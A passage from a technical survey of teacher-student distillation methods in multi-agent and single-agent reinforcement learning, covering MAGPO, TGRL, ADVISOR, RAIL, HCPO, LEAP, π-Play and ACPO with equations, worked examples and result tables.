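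$$L_{\text{teacher}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A,\ \bar\rho_i A\big) - m_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu_i(\cdot \mid s, a_{<i}) \,\|\, \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)\big)\Big]$$

averaged over agents and time steps. In ordinary PPO, $\bar\rho_i$ is $\rho_i$ cut off at $1 - \epsilon$ and $1 + \epsilon$, which removes any incentive to change a probability by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ in one update. MAGPO clips twice:

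$$\bar\rho_i = \operatorname{clip}\left(\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\pi_i},\ \frac{1}{\delta},\ \delta\right)\frac{\pi_i}{\mu_i^{\text{old}}},\ 1 - \epsilon,\ 1 + \epsilon\right)$$

All the probabilities here are for the action taken. The inner clip compares the teacher's probability with the student's, using a bound $\delta > 1$. Once the teacher's probability is more than $\delta$ times the student's, or less than $1/\delta$ of it, the reward stops pushing it further away.

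Clipping can stop the teacher from moving away from the student, but it can't bring the teacher back if the student has fallen behind. The KL term is used for this, and the mask $m_i$ controls when it applies. When the ratio $\mu_i/\pi_i$ is outside the band from $1/\delta$ to $\delta$, $m_i$ equals 1 and the KL term is switched on. Inside the band, $m_i$ equals 0 and the teacher learns from reward as usual.

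As an example, let $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 1.5$. The teacher gave an action a probability of 55%, and the action went better than expected:

| Student's probability | Ordinary limit | Limit from the band | What happens to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 75% | may rise to 66% |
| 40% | 66% | 60% | may rise to 60% |
| 30% | 66% | 45% | stops rising, and the KL term pulls it back |

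The students minimise

$$L_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i) \,\|\, \mu_i(\cdot \mid s, a_{<i})\big) - \lambda \min\big(\sigma_i A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\sigma_i, 1 - \epsilon, 1 + \epsilon)\, A\big)\Big]$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the student's probability for the action taken, divided by the acting teacher's. The first term is copying, this time with the student first. The second is ordinary PPO on the teacher's experience, with weight $\lambda$.

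The band also limits coordination that the students couldn't reproduce. In the sum-to-ten game, if the students choose between two numbers at random, $\delta = 1.5$ caps the last agent's probability of naming the matching number at about 67%, so the teacher can't learn to depend on perfect matching.

### How far the improvement theorem reaches

Li and colleagues prove that the students' expected reward never falls from one pass of the loop to the next:

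$$J(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J(\pi_k)$$

The argument is short. The new students are at least as close to the improved teacher as the old ones were, because they minimise that distance. Substituting the formula for the improved teacher gives, in every state,

$$\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{k+1}}[Q_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[Q_k]\big) \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{k+1} \,\|\, \pi_k) \ge 0$$

So in every state, the new students choose actions that are on average at least as good as the old students' actions, assuming the students follow the old policy afterwards. A standard result then implies that following the new policy throughout is at least as good as following the old one.

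The theorem assumes that every agent sees the global state, that the policies are tables with a separate entry for each state, and that the values, the teacher's step, the copying and the reset are exact. The algorithm that Li and colleagues tested meets none of these conditions. It uses neural networks, local observations, a few gradient steps and a partial reset. Its students also share parameters and train on reward simultaneously. Li and colleagues note that updating the students one after another would preserve the guarantee for the training on reward, but they saw no benefit from it and it would be slower.

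Partial views are the most serious departure. A student then has to use the same probabilities in several states, so a change can help in one and hurt in another. The inequality above holds only on average over the states that the old policy visits. The new policy may more often visit the states where the change hurts, so improvement is no longer certain unless the steps are small.

Even where the theorem applies, steady improvement can still end at a suboptimal policy. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for methods that update one agent at a time, which have a similar guarantee. Two agents each pick A, B or C. The team earns 5 if both pick A, 10 if both pick B and 20 if both pick C, but loses 20 if their choices differ. If both agents start by picking A 60% of the time, agent-by-agent updates end at the Nash equilibrium (A, A), which earns 5 instead of 20.

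Li and colleagues derive an equivalence between MAGPO's student updates and agent-by-agent updates, but it is accurate only for small steps. Suppose the agents split the other 40% evenly between B and C. With a step size of 0.5, an exact joint update moves 99% of the teacher's probability to (C, C), while an agent-by-agent update raises agent 1's probability of A to 99%. With a step size of 0.05, the joint update also raises the probability of A, to 65%, and students that follow such steps end up at (A, A).

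MAGPO takes small steps in practice, and its band adds to the difficulty. An autoregressive teacher could learn to answer C with C, but if the student picks C 20% of the time, $\delta = 1.5$ limits the teacher to giving that answer about 30% of the time. Picking C first would then still lose 8 on average. The band keeps the teacher easy to copy, but it can also prevent the teacher from finding a better plan.

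### MAGPO on 43 tasks

Li and colleagues compared MAGPO with five other methods on 43 tasks from six groups of environments, with 10 seeds per task and 20 million steps of training. Sable served as the teacher. The students beat every baseline with separately acting agents on 32 tasks, and beat all the baselines, including the centrally controlled MAT and Sable, on 20. Some of these wins are so small that they appear as ties in the printed averages, which are rounded to two decimals and show only 27 of the 32 wins and 15 of the 20. More than half of the 27 come from the robot warehouse, where MAGPO beat the other separately acting methods on all 15 tasks.

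The table gives average scores on six tasks, where higher is better. "Copying without limits" is the baseline that Li and colleagues call CTDS.

| Task | MAGPO | Copying without limits | MAPPO | MAT (central) | Sable (central) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoordSum, 5 agents | 157.6 | 19.6 | 142.5 | 86.9 | 48.4 |
| Medium warehouse, 4 agents, hard | 8.5 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 agents | 31.0 | 14.4 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 43.6 |
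| Spreading out, 5 agents | −18.7 | −20.4 | −22.8 | −25.3 | −12.8 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

That baseline is MAGPO without the double clipping, the mask and the students' reward-based loss, not the system by Zhao and colleagues. The comparison is therefore a good test of what those three parts add, but it doesn't show how MAGPO compares with published teacher-student systems such as CTDS, PTDE or TAD-PPO. Adding the reward-based loss to the baseline helped little in a separate test, so most of the difference probably comes from the limits on the teacher. In the foraging tasks, the limits make little difference because the baseline already scores close to the maximum.

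CoordSum, which Li and colleagues designed to expose the weakness of plain copying, shows the largest effect. It is a repeated version of the sum game with a changing target and an opponent that tries to guess the first agent's number from its past choices. A correct sum earns 2 if the opponent guesses wrong and 1 if it guesses right. This gives the teacher a reason to randomise, and students that copy it no longer reach the target. The students don't need shared randomness, because all the agents see the step count and could use it to change plans together. MAPPO, which has no teacher, scored slightly higher than MAGPO on the two three-agent versions, so on those tasks MAGPO fixes a problem the teacher creates but gets no benefit from having a teacher.

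Tuning $\delta$ matters more than tuning any other part of the method. In the CoordSum task above, a small value worked better, since an unconstrained teacher learns policies that its students can't copy. In the medium warehouse, a small value slowed learning, because the students could follow the teacher well enough without such a tight constraint. Engineers can't know in advance which kind of task they have, so they have to find the value by trial and error. Li and colleagues allowed 40 tuning trials per task.

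The choice of teacher also affects how well the students perform. MAT was the better teacher in the eight-agent warehouse, but it produced worse students than Sable in a ten-agent spreading-out task, where it also performs worse when controlling the team itself. Results on CoordSum suggest that the stronger controller isn't always the better teacher. Sable scores only 48.4 when it controls the team itself, but students trained with a Sable teacher under MAGPO's limits score 157.6.

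Another test reduced only the size of the student networks, in a battle with five randomly chosen units on each side. MAGPO outperformed plain copying at every size, and its lead grew as the students shrank. A student may also fail to follow the teacher because its network is too small, and the limit responds to the gap between them whatever the cause.

None of these experiments used the simulator's true state, because MAT and Sable read only the agents' combined observations. Li and colleagues expect that using the true state could improve the guidance. It would also widen the gap between what the teacher knows and what the students know, so the results don't show how well the limits would work with a teacher that sees things no agent observes.

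### Penalising what the student can't predict

Instead of limiting each update, engineers can make disagreement with the student costly. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward at every step:

$$r'(s, a) = r(s, a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)$$

Adding the divergence between teacher and student to the teacher's loss pulls the teacher's action probabilities towards the student's in the states it visits. Penalising the divergence in the reward also changes which states it visits. Because the teacher maximises its total reward over time, it learns to avoid situations in which the student could not match its actions.

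The students in this work receive camera images, which take a lot of computation to simulate. The researchers therefore train a third network, a proxy student, to predict the student's behaviour from the teacher's observations. In one task, only 128 of 4,096 parallel simulations needed to produce images.

The effect is clearest in a maze where the teacher can tell safe cells from lava but the students cannot. An ordinary teacher takes the safe path through the maze, and its students walk into the lava trying to copy it. The penalised teacher takes a longer route that the students can copy.

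The other two tasks each involve a single robot. A quadrotor has to avoid obstacles, and an arm has to open a drawer without blocking its own camera. The table gives the students' success rates in percent, with standard deviations over three runs for the quadrotor and five for the drawer.

| Training method | Quadrotor | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's runs | 5 ± 4 | 16 ± 15 |
| DAgger | 8 ± 3 | 34 ± 31 |
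| Same system, teacher ignores the student | 38 ± 11 | 61 ± 18 |
| Full system | 46 ± 4 | 88 ± 7 |

Much of the lead over DAgger comes from other parts of the system, mainly a final network layer that teacher and student share. Adapting the teacher adds 8 points for the quadrotor, which is within the variation between runs, and 27 points for the drawer. The quadrotor's behaviour did change as intended. The average angle between its camera and its direction of flight fell from 63 to 32 degrees, so it could see more of the obstacles ahead. The student still failed more than half of its flights, whereas the teachers succeeded in over 98%.

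On the drawer task, the direct pull on the teacher's action probabilities gave 74% success when used alone. The reward penalty alone gave 47%, lower than with no adaptation, though with a spread of 37 points. Using both gave 77% to 95%, depending on which of four weights the penalty had.

TigerDoor-alt helps explain why the weight matters. Given a fixed student, the best policy for a teacher with penalty weight $\lambda$ is $\mu(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a)\exp(r(s, a)/\lambda)$, which is the guided policy optimisation update with a step size of $1/\lambda$. With a weight of 1, a student that learns the teacher's average would get stuck going left 71% of the time. Reaching the optimum would take a weight above 2.1. A penalty that is too light leaves a gap, but in longer tasks one that is too heavy can make the teacher give up worthwhile actions only because the student hasn't learned them yet.

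Messikommer and colleagues motivate the penalty with a bound on how much worse the student can do than the teacher. The bound grows with the square root of the divergence between the two, and it is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is uninformative unless the average divergence is below about 0.00005, so the case for the penalty rests on the experiments.

### Removing the private information

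*RAIL* leaves the reward alone and restricts the teacher's input instead. One network encodes the teacher's observation as a list of numbers $z^T$, and another encodes the student's observation of the same moment as $z^S$. A contrastive loss trains the two encoders to produce matching lists for the same moment and different lists for different moments:

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z^T_i \cdot z^S_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z^T_i \cdot z^S_j / \tau)}$$

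Here $i$ and $j$ number the moments in a batch, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The full loss adds a matching term in the other direction. Information that only the teacher has can't help match the lists, so the encoders tend to drop it. A single policy then learns from reward using $z^T$ and runs on $z^S$ at deployment, so no separate copying stage is needed.

Two further losses pull matching lists closer together and keep the policy's outputs steady while the encoders change. The encoders must not be trained on the reward, because that would push them to reintroduce the teacher's private information.

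The experiments use four single-agent tasks. In Corners, only the teacher knows which corner is the goal. In TunnelVision, the student sees just the three cells in front of it. In CollectHealth, the student has to use a camera to find boxes. In QuarterCheetah, the student controls a running robot and sees half of each image. The table gives the students' total reward for QuarterCheetah and their success rates for the other tasks.

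| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| Student-Informed Teacher Training | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 721 |
| RAIL, reward also trains the encoders | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 1,899 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |

The RAIL researchers tested the explanation in two ways. A network that predicted the goal corner from the teacher's encoding was right 25.4% of the time, no better than guessing among four corners, although it predicted the agent's position perfectly. When the students received as much information as their teachers, all the copying methods performed nearly as well as the teacher. So missing information was the main reason for the failures in the table.

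RAIL's teacher in Corners doesn't know where the goal is and has to search, as the student would. That makes the teacher easy to copy but gives up the advantage of knowing more. Plain reinforcement learning solves the first two tasks equally well. RAIL helps when the student works from images, because the teacher's compact observations help to train a good encoder. The margin in QuarterCheetah is hard to interpret, since the researchers had to lower the learning rate of the method without a teacher to keep it stable. The researchers offer no formal guarantee that the student can reproduce everything the teacher learns.

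In a team, if each agent's part of the teacher used only what that agent can see, the teacher would lose the global view it uses to coordinate the agents.

### Coordinating through a few instructions

Liu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *HCPO*, presented at the AAAI conference, keep the global view but reduce what it can express. A central conductor reads the state and picks one of $K$ instructions $M$, much as a football coach might call for a high press. Each agent then acts independently, given the instruction:

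$$\mu(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \sum_{M=1}^{K} w(M \mid s) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s, M)$$

This joint policy can represent several coordinated plans, one per instruction. For deployment, each agent receives a local conductor, a small network trained with a cross-entropy loss to predict the central conductor's choice from that agent's own observation. The agents can already carry out every instruction, so the local conductors only need to copy the choice of instruction.

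Liu and colleagues prove that the joint policy never gets worse during training, but the proof covers only the central conductor, not its local copies. If two instructions are equally likely and each local conductor samples its own independently, two agents follow the same plan only half the time, as in the sum-to-ten game. Local conductors can avoid this mismatch if they always pick the most likely instruction and their observations lead them to the same one.

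The local copies seem to have agreed well enough in the published tests, where a team with local conductors reached about the same median reward as one with a central conductor, and clearly more than a team with none. HCPO won at least 90% of games on all five StarCraft maps, and its reward in one simulated running task was 23% higher than the next best method's. Liu and colleagues compared HCPO mainly with methods that update agents one at a time, and with no other system that has a central teacher, so these results don't show whether a few instructions are easier to pass on than the joint actions of a teacher like MAGPO's.

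## Letting the team's reward correct the teacher

Keeping a teacher's behaviour simple enough for its students to imitate means retraining it alongside them, which is impossible for a path planner and may be impractical for a large model. Engineers can instead leave the teacher unchanged and train the students on reward as well as on its answers, so that they can depart from it where copying it would earn less reward. MAGPO's students already have such a reward term, but its weight stays fixed during training. Several other methods automatically adjust the balance between reward and imitation.

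### One objective with two parts

Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, write the combined objective for a single student as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t - \alpha\, c_t\big)\Big], \qquad c_t = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid h_t) \log \mu(a \mid s_t)$$

The penalty $c_t$ is large when the student takes actions that the teacher would rarely take, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the reward.

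A fixed weight is hard to choose. In TigerDoor, the best student pays 0.1 to listen before it opens a door, which its teacher never does. The penalty for an action the teacher never takes is infinite, so Shenfeld and colleagues cap it. With a cap of 5, the student's two options are worth:

| Weight $\alpha$ | Guess a door | Listen first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

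Above a weight of 0.16, the student goes back to guessing. Calculating that threshold requires already knowing the best policy. In the two-door game, by contrast, agent 2 disagrees with the teacher half the time whichever door it prefers, so the penalty is the same for both doors and any weight on reward is enough to make agent 2 go left.

### ADVISOR: an imitator as a test

Weihs and colleagues proposed ADVISOR in 2020. It sets the balance separately for each situation:

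1. An auxiliary imitator, which can share most of its network with the student, learns only by copying the teacher.
2. In each situation, the method measures the KL divergence $d$ from the teacher's action probabilities to the imitator's.
3. The student minimises $w$ times the copying loss plus $(1 - w)$ times an ordinary reinforcement learning loss, where $w = e^{-\kappa d}$ and $\kappa$ is a constant.

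The test compares the teacher with the imitator rather than the student, because the student may differ from the teacher for good reasons, while the imitator differs only because it lacks information or hasn't finished learning. If the imitator matches the teacher exactly, $w = 1$ and the student only copies. If the teacher chooses between two actions based on something the imitator can't see, $d$ is $\log 2$, and with $\kappa = 4$ copying gets a weight of only 1/16.

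Weihs and colleagues tested this on their task with a coded door, where an imitating student picks one of the poisoned doors, and on mazes with rivers of lava. In one version of the maze, the teacher gives random advice near the goal. The table shows the expected best reward from ten random choices of training settings.

| Training method | Coded door | Lava maze | Lava maze, corrupted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
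| Reward alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation alone | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Imitation then reward, or a fixed mixture | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| ADVISOR and its variants | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Copying first and switching to reward later fails on the coded door because the student must unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then find the whole code by chance. ADVISOR also copes with the corrupted teacher, although its developers didn't design it for that. It puts less weight on copying near the goal because no imitator can predict the random advice given there.

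The rule can go wrong because it measures whether the student can predict the teacher, not whether following the teacher is a good idea. A teacher that makes the same mistake every time is easy to predict, so it keeps its full weight. But if a robot can pass an obstacle on either side and the teacher picks a side for a reason the robot can't see, the rule discards advice that would have worked.

Shenfeld and colleagues found a third weakness in a maze version of TigerDoor. A button off the direct route reveals which of two corridors leads to the goal. Until the corridors split, the teacher's route is the same in every episode, so the imitator matches it and the student follows it past the button. The weight on reward rises only at the split, after the student has passed the button. Their adaptation of ADVISOR did no better in this maze than plain imitation.

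### TGRL: a rival trained on reward alone

Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning (TGRL), the method that Shenfeld and colleagues propose, judges the teacher by results. It trains the student $\pi$ on the combined objective and a second policy $\pi_R$ on reward alone, and requires the student to earn at least as much as the second policy. To enforce this, the method adds the difference in reward to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. Writing $J_R$ for expected reward and $J_I$ for the negative of the total penalty, the result is

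$$J_R(\pi) + \alpha J_I(\pi) + \lambda\big(J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_R)\big) = (1 + \lambda)\Big(J_R(\pi) + \tfrac{\alpha}{1 + \lambda} J_I(\pi)\Big) - \lambda J_R(\pi_R)$$

The student's problem therefore keeps its old form, with the teacher's weight reduced from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/(1 + \lambda)$. After each round of training, the multiplier changes by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta\,\big(J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_R)\big)$$

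where $\eta$ is a step size. (The pseudocode in the paper has a plus sign, which would increase the teacher's weight when it does harm.) Suppose $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are all 1, so the teacher's weight is 0.5. If the student earns 0.5 and its rival 0.9, $\lambda$ rises to 1.4 and the weight falls to 0.42. If the results are the other way round, $\lambda$ falls to 0.6 and the weight rises to 0.63.

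Each policy collects half of the experience, and both learn from all of it. The method estimates the difference in reward from this stored experience, so it doesn't have to run extra episodes.

The hardest test used a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen to a target position. The teacher knew the pen's position and velocity, while the student had only touch sensors and the state of its own joints, so it had to run its fingers along the pen to find out where it was. Over 1,000 random starts and targets, reward alone gave 47% success, imitation 54%, TGRL 73% and the teacher 78%. TGRL kept 84% of the teacher's advantage over reward alone, and imitation kept 23%. TGRL also beat every fixed weight the researchers tried on this task.

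The method uses one weight for the teacher in all situations, so the student can't follow the teacher closely in one part of a task and ignore it in another. The method also needs $\pi_R$ to be competent. If $\pi_R$ never learns to get any reward, the student always looks better, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the teacher keeps its maximum weight, even if a better policy would depart from the teacher's. Sharing experience reduces this risk because $\pi_R$ can learn from the guided student's experience.

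### A prior in place of the reward

Both rules need a reward during training. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, consider tasks where nobody can write one down, and only a simulator and the teacher's demonstrations are available. Their method has three stages:

1. It infers which rewards would explain the demonstrations, allowing for the fact that the teacher knew something hidden.
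2. Engineers add a prior belief about the reward for exploratory actions that the teacher never demonstrates. They express it as a fraction $k$ of the highest possible reward.
3. Reinforcement learning in the simulator finds the policy with the best average result, given these rewards and the student's uncertainty about the hidden information.

Their main example is a harsher tiger problem, in which the treasure gives a reward of 10, the tiger a penalty of 100 and listening a penalty of 1. If listening always reveals where the tiger is, a student that listens first gets $10 - 1 = 9$, ignoring the discount factor. A student that copies the teacher's average policy gets $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 - \tfrac12 \cdot 100 = -45$ on average.

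In the experiment, listening gave the right answer only 85% of the time. Opening a door after one hint would lose 6.5 reward on average, while opening it after two hints that agree would gain about 6.7, before subtracting the penalty for listening. As the average value of $k$ approached 1, the agent listened more and found the treasure more often. At exactly 1, listening was worth as much as the treasure, so the agent never opened a door. When the average was low, the agent listened less and met the tiger more often.

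This method thus uses the prior where TGRL uses measured reward, and if the prior is a bad guess, it leads to bad behaviour. Engineers must also list in advance which actions count as exploration. Teams trained in a simulator usually have a reward already, so the method is mainly useful for teams without one.

### Language models that must look or search

Recent work on language models combines teachers and rewards in similar ways. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about small details in large images. The teacher receives an enlarged crop of the relevant part, while the student receives the whole image and a tool for zooming in. The relevant part typically fills 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's.

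The crop teacher answers correctly far more often, but it doesn't need to zoom, so it never demonstrates zooming. The untrained model zoomed on every question, while students trained with four existing distillation methods zoomed on only 7% to 59% of them. These students also agreed with false statements about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often.

LEAP trains three of the student's decisions, each with a different signal. The teacher's probabilities train what the student answers. The reward for where it zooms is the overlap between the student's chosen region and the teacher's crop, minus a penalty for extra tool calls. To train when it zooms, LEAP has the student answer each question several times without zooming, then makes zooming more likely on the questions it often gets wrong.

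LEAP averaged 82.2% on six benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 76.8% for Vision-OPD, an earlier method that only copies the crop teacher. With 9 billion parameters, the figures were 82.6% and 79.1%. LEAP students used the zoom tool on 87% of questions. The reward may not explain the whole improvement over Vision-OPD, because LEAP also has a better target to copy and a procedure that makes the model zoom during testing. The next table shows the smaller model's accuracy, in percent, with both held constant.

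| Training signals | ZoomBench | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 66.3 | 81.9 |
| Copying, reward for where to zoom | 67.3 | 81.9 |
| Copying, training on when to zoom | 67.6 | 81.6 |
| All three (LEAP) | 69.6 | 82.2 |

The two extra signals add over three points on ZoomBench, which tests fine detail, but only about 0.4 points on average. Most of LEAP's lead over Vision-OPD therefore comes from other sources.

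Dai and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers instead of overlap with the crop. With that reward, the student zoomed in on the right place for 43% of questions, down from 79%. The whole image stays in view after zooming, so a student can zoom in on the wrong place and still get the reward by answering correctly.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *π-Play*, do reward final answers. They train a model to answer questions by searching an encyclopedia. An examiner model writes each question by following a chain of searches. The teacher sees that chain, and the student sees only the question. The student maximises

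$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\text{answer is correct}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)\big]$$

with the divergence averaged over the words it writes. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks between rounds of training, from 0.1 to 0.03 for the model in the table. The teacher's parameters are a slow-moving average of the student's, so the two stay fairly close. The table gives the sum of the scores on seven benchmarks, where the maximum is 700.

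| Training signals | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 248.9 | 265.5 |
| Reward and teacher, best fixed weight for that round | 263.8 | 268.4 |
| Reward and teacher, shrinking weight | 264.9 | 277.2 |

One round with the teacher achieved about as much as three without it. A teacher that saw only the correct answer did not help, and the final score was 264.1. Nearly half of the final lead over training on reward alone comes from Bamboogle, a benchmark of 125 questions, where the difference is seven answers. The early lead is larger and spread across more benchmarks. π-Play has three roles, but they are not a team with a shared reward, and the student works alone once trained.

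### Whether the teacher goes to waste

An objection to all these methods is that a student that falls back on reward gives up the step-by-step guidance a teacher provides. Reward may arrive only at the end of an episode and vary with luck. If trial and error could find a good policy, engineers might not need a teacher.

The results do not support the strong form of this objection. Training on reward alone earned nothing on the coded door, yet ADVISOR solved it. The teacher probably still helped with the code. Once a student has started entering it, the next digit is the same in every episode, so an imitator can learn it and the imitation loss keeps its weight. Shenfeld and colleagues report a similar result in a lava maze where training on reward alone never succeeded. TGRL reached 65% success there with a teacher that succeeded only 40% of the time. In both cases the teacher brought the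 student to places where it could learn from reward.

The usual reply to the objection is that only reward reflects what the students can do. This is true with a fixed teacher, whose answers are the same whether or not the students can follow them, but an adaptive teacher, as in guided policy optimisation, can pass on reward in a form they can use. The LEAP experiment adds the condition that the reward must depend on the behaviour the teacher fails to show. Zhang and colleagues describe reward as unbiased but noisy, and the teacher's guidance as steadier but possibly biased. This trade-off favours giving the teacher a large weight early in training and a smaller one later, as happened in both π-Play and the pen task.

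### One reward for several agents

Of these five methods, only ADVISOR has a published test on a team. Weihs and colleagues used a navigation task in which agents with a short sight range must cooperate, with MADDPG as the reward-based learner. Rewards closer to zero are better:

| Training method | After 10% of training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | −561.8 | −456.0 |
| Imitation alone | −460.3 | −416.7 |
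| Fixed mixture | −475.5 | −424.6 |
| ADVISOR | −419.9 | −405.6 |

The fixed mixture did worse than imitation alone, so adding reward helped only with a suitable weight. ADVISOR's lead was large early on and modest at the end. These results come from one task, where the teacher did not have to coordinate the agents as tightly as in Hallway or the sum-to-ten game.

These rules were not built for teams, where a shared reward doesn't show which agent failed to imitate the teacher. Suppose nine robots can copy their teacher perfectly, but the tenth needs to look around a corner first, which the teacher never does. TGRL would compare the reward of the whole guided team with that of a team trained without a teacher. The guided team may well earn more because of the nine, and TGRL would then increase the teacher's weight for all ten. Giving each robot its own weight would require a separate comparison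 for each, such as an extra team in which only that robot trains without the teacher.

ADVISOR's test can run for each agent separately because it does not use reward. In the two-door game, the imitator for agent 1 matches the teacher and the one for agent 2 does not, so agent 1 would copy the teacher and agent 2 would learn from reward, which leads to the best decentralised pair. But the test can miss failures of coordination. In the sum-to-ten game, each imitator can match its own agent's marginal exactly, so every agent copies with full weight and the team fails half the time.

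### Training the team without a teacher

If reward has to correct the teacher anyway, a better reward-based method might make the teacher unnecessary. ACPO (Matsunaga et al., 2026) is meant to give separate agents the benefits of joint learning directly. It treats the agents as if they chose one after another, but gives later agents the action probabilities of earlier ones instead of their actions. If all agents see the same state, agent 3 can calculate the probabilities of agents 1 and 2 by running copies of their policies, so the agents don't have to communicate.

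Each agent $i$ has its own value estimate $V_i$, which takes the probabilities of the earlier agents into account. With two agents and no discounting, the errors that drive learning are

$$\zeta_1 = V_2 - V_1, \qquad \zeta_2 = r + V_1' - V_2$$

where $V_1'$ is agent 1's estimate at the next time step. Suppose $V_1 = 10$, and agent 1's choice of probabilities raises the outlook to $V_2 = 12$. The team then receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state worth 9. The first error is $+2$ and the second is $1 + 9 - 12 = -2$. The team as a whole did exactly as well as expected, but the method can tell the two contributions apart, which a single shared reward does not allow.

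Matsunaga and colleagues prove that the agents' separate updates add up to one step on the gradient of the joint policy. With exact tables and a fully visible state, a version of the method reaches the best joint policy. In their game with payoffs of 5, 10 and 20, it finds the payoff of 20 from any starting point.

With local views, an agent can no longer calculate its teammates' probabilities, so it learns to predict them from its own history by minimising the KL divergence between its predictions and the actual probabilities. Even this teacher-free method involves some distillation, with the same limit on what an agent can infer from its own history. The guarantee does not cover this case.

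In simulated warehouses, ACPO beat MAPPO with the same training settings, and its lead grew with the number of robots, up to twelve. The gain disappeared when the researchers removed the chain of value estimates but kept the extra inputs. In five randomised StarCraft battles, ACPO beat QMIX in three and beat both MAPPO and HAPPO, a method that updates agents one at a time, in all five. The computation needed to predict teammates grows with the square of the team's size.

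Matsunaga and colleagues did not compare ACPO with any method that has a teacher, but MAGPO also beat MAPPO in the warehouse, so the two approaches share a baseline there. ACPO has no teacher to imitate, so it avoids the imitation gap. However, it still has to find rewards by trial and error, and it has no guidance where that fails, as on the coded door.

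## Blind spots that students take over from the teacher

A blind spot is a situation that the teacher handles badly or never demonstrates, so its students don't learn to handle it well either. Blind spots have five main origins, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. In the table, "direct" means that an experiment measured the blind spot in students, and "argued" means that the blind spot follows from how training works, but no experiment isolates it.

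| Origin of the fault | Evidence from teams | Evidence from single agents |
|---|---|---|
| Skills the teacher never needs | direct | direct |
| Recoveries missing from the data | mostly argued | direct |
| Errors in the teacher's reward or simulator | argued | direct only for errors planted in a teacher's output |
| One teacher for the whole team | argued, with one partial test | does not apply |
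| Traits that the data do not show | argued | direct, in language models |

### Skills the teacher never needs

In the two-door game, suppose agent 1 can send agent 2 a signal before they choose, at a cost of 0.1. If agent 1 signals only when the prize is on the right, and agent 2 goes left unless it receives a signal, the pair finds the prize every time and earns

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot (1 - 0.1) = 1.45$$

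A central teacher sends both agents to the correct door and earns 1.5. Signalling would only lower its reward, so it never signals, and neither do its students, who still earn 0.75. The avoidable part of their shortfall has grown from 0.25 to 0.70, because a decentralised pair could now earn nearly as much as the teacher.

Training on reward may not fix this. If agent 1 never signals and agent 2 always goes left, whatever it receives, neither can gain by changing alone. Agent 1 would lose reward by sending signals that have no effect, and agent 2 has no signals to respond to. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the same difficulty, noting that a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly.

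Students can instead learn what to send each other from the copying loss, as in CESMA and *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate*. Lin and colleagues argue that an expert makes messages easier to learn. When a team fails, the reward doesn't show whether the speaker or the listener was wrong, but the expert provides the listener's correct action. They also tried having the agents copy their movements from the expert and learn their messages from reward, but this did not work well in preliminary tests.

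A recent version is *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (Koirala and Campbell, 2026), in which robots must reach their goals without colliding and each observes only its own goal and its nearest neighbour. The teacher sees all the robots, and its recorded runs contain no messages. At every step, each student turns its observation into a short list of numbers and sends the list to the others as a message. The receiver combines the messages, giving more weight to the more relevant ones, and a flow-matching model uses the result to generate the receiver's next movements. As in CESMA, the copying error passes back through the receiver to the senders. A second loss trains the combined messages to predict what the receiver will observe next.

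The table gives the percentage of robots that reached their goals without a collision. All the students trained on recordings of four robots. The uncooperative robots head straight for their goals and ignore the others.

| Policy | 4 robots | 4 robots, 2 uncooperative | 8 robots | 8 robots, 2 uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100 | 90 | 98 | 95 |
| Students with messages | 97 | 80 | 92 | 79 |
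| Same system without messages | 31 | 36 | 52 | 48 |
| Plain copying | 62 | 56 | 48 | 67 |
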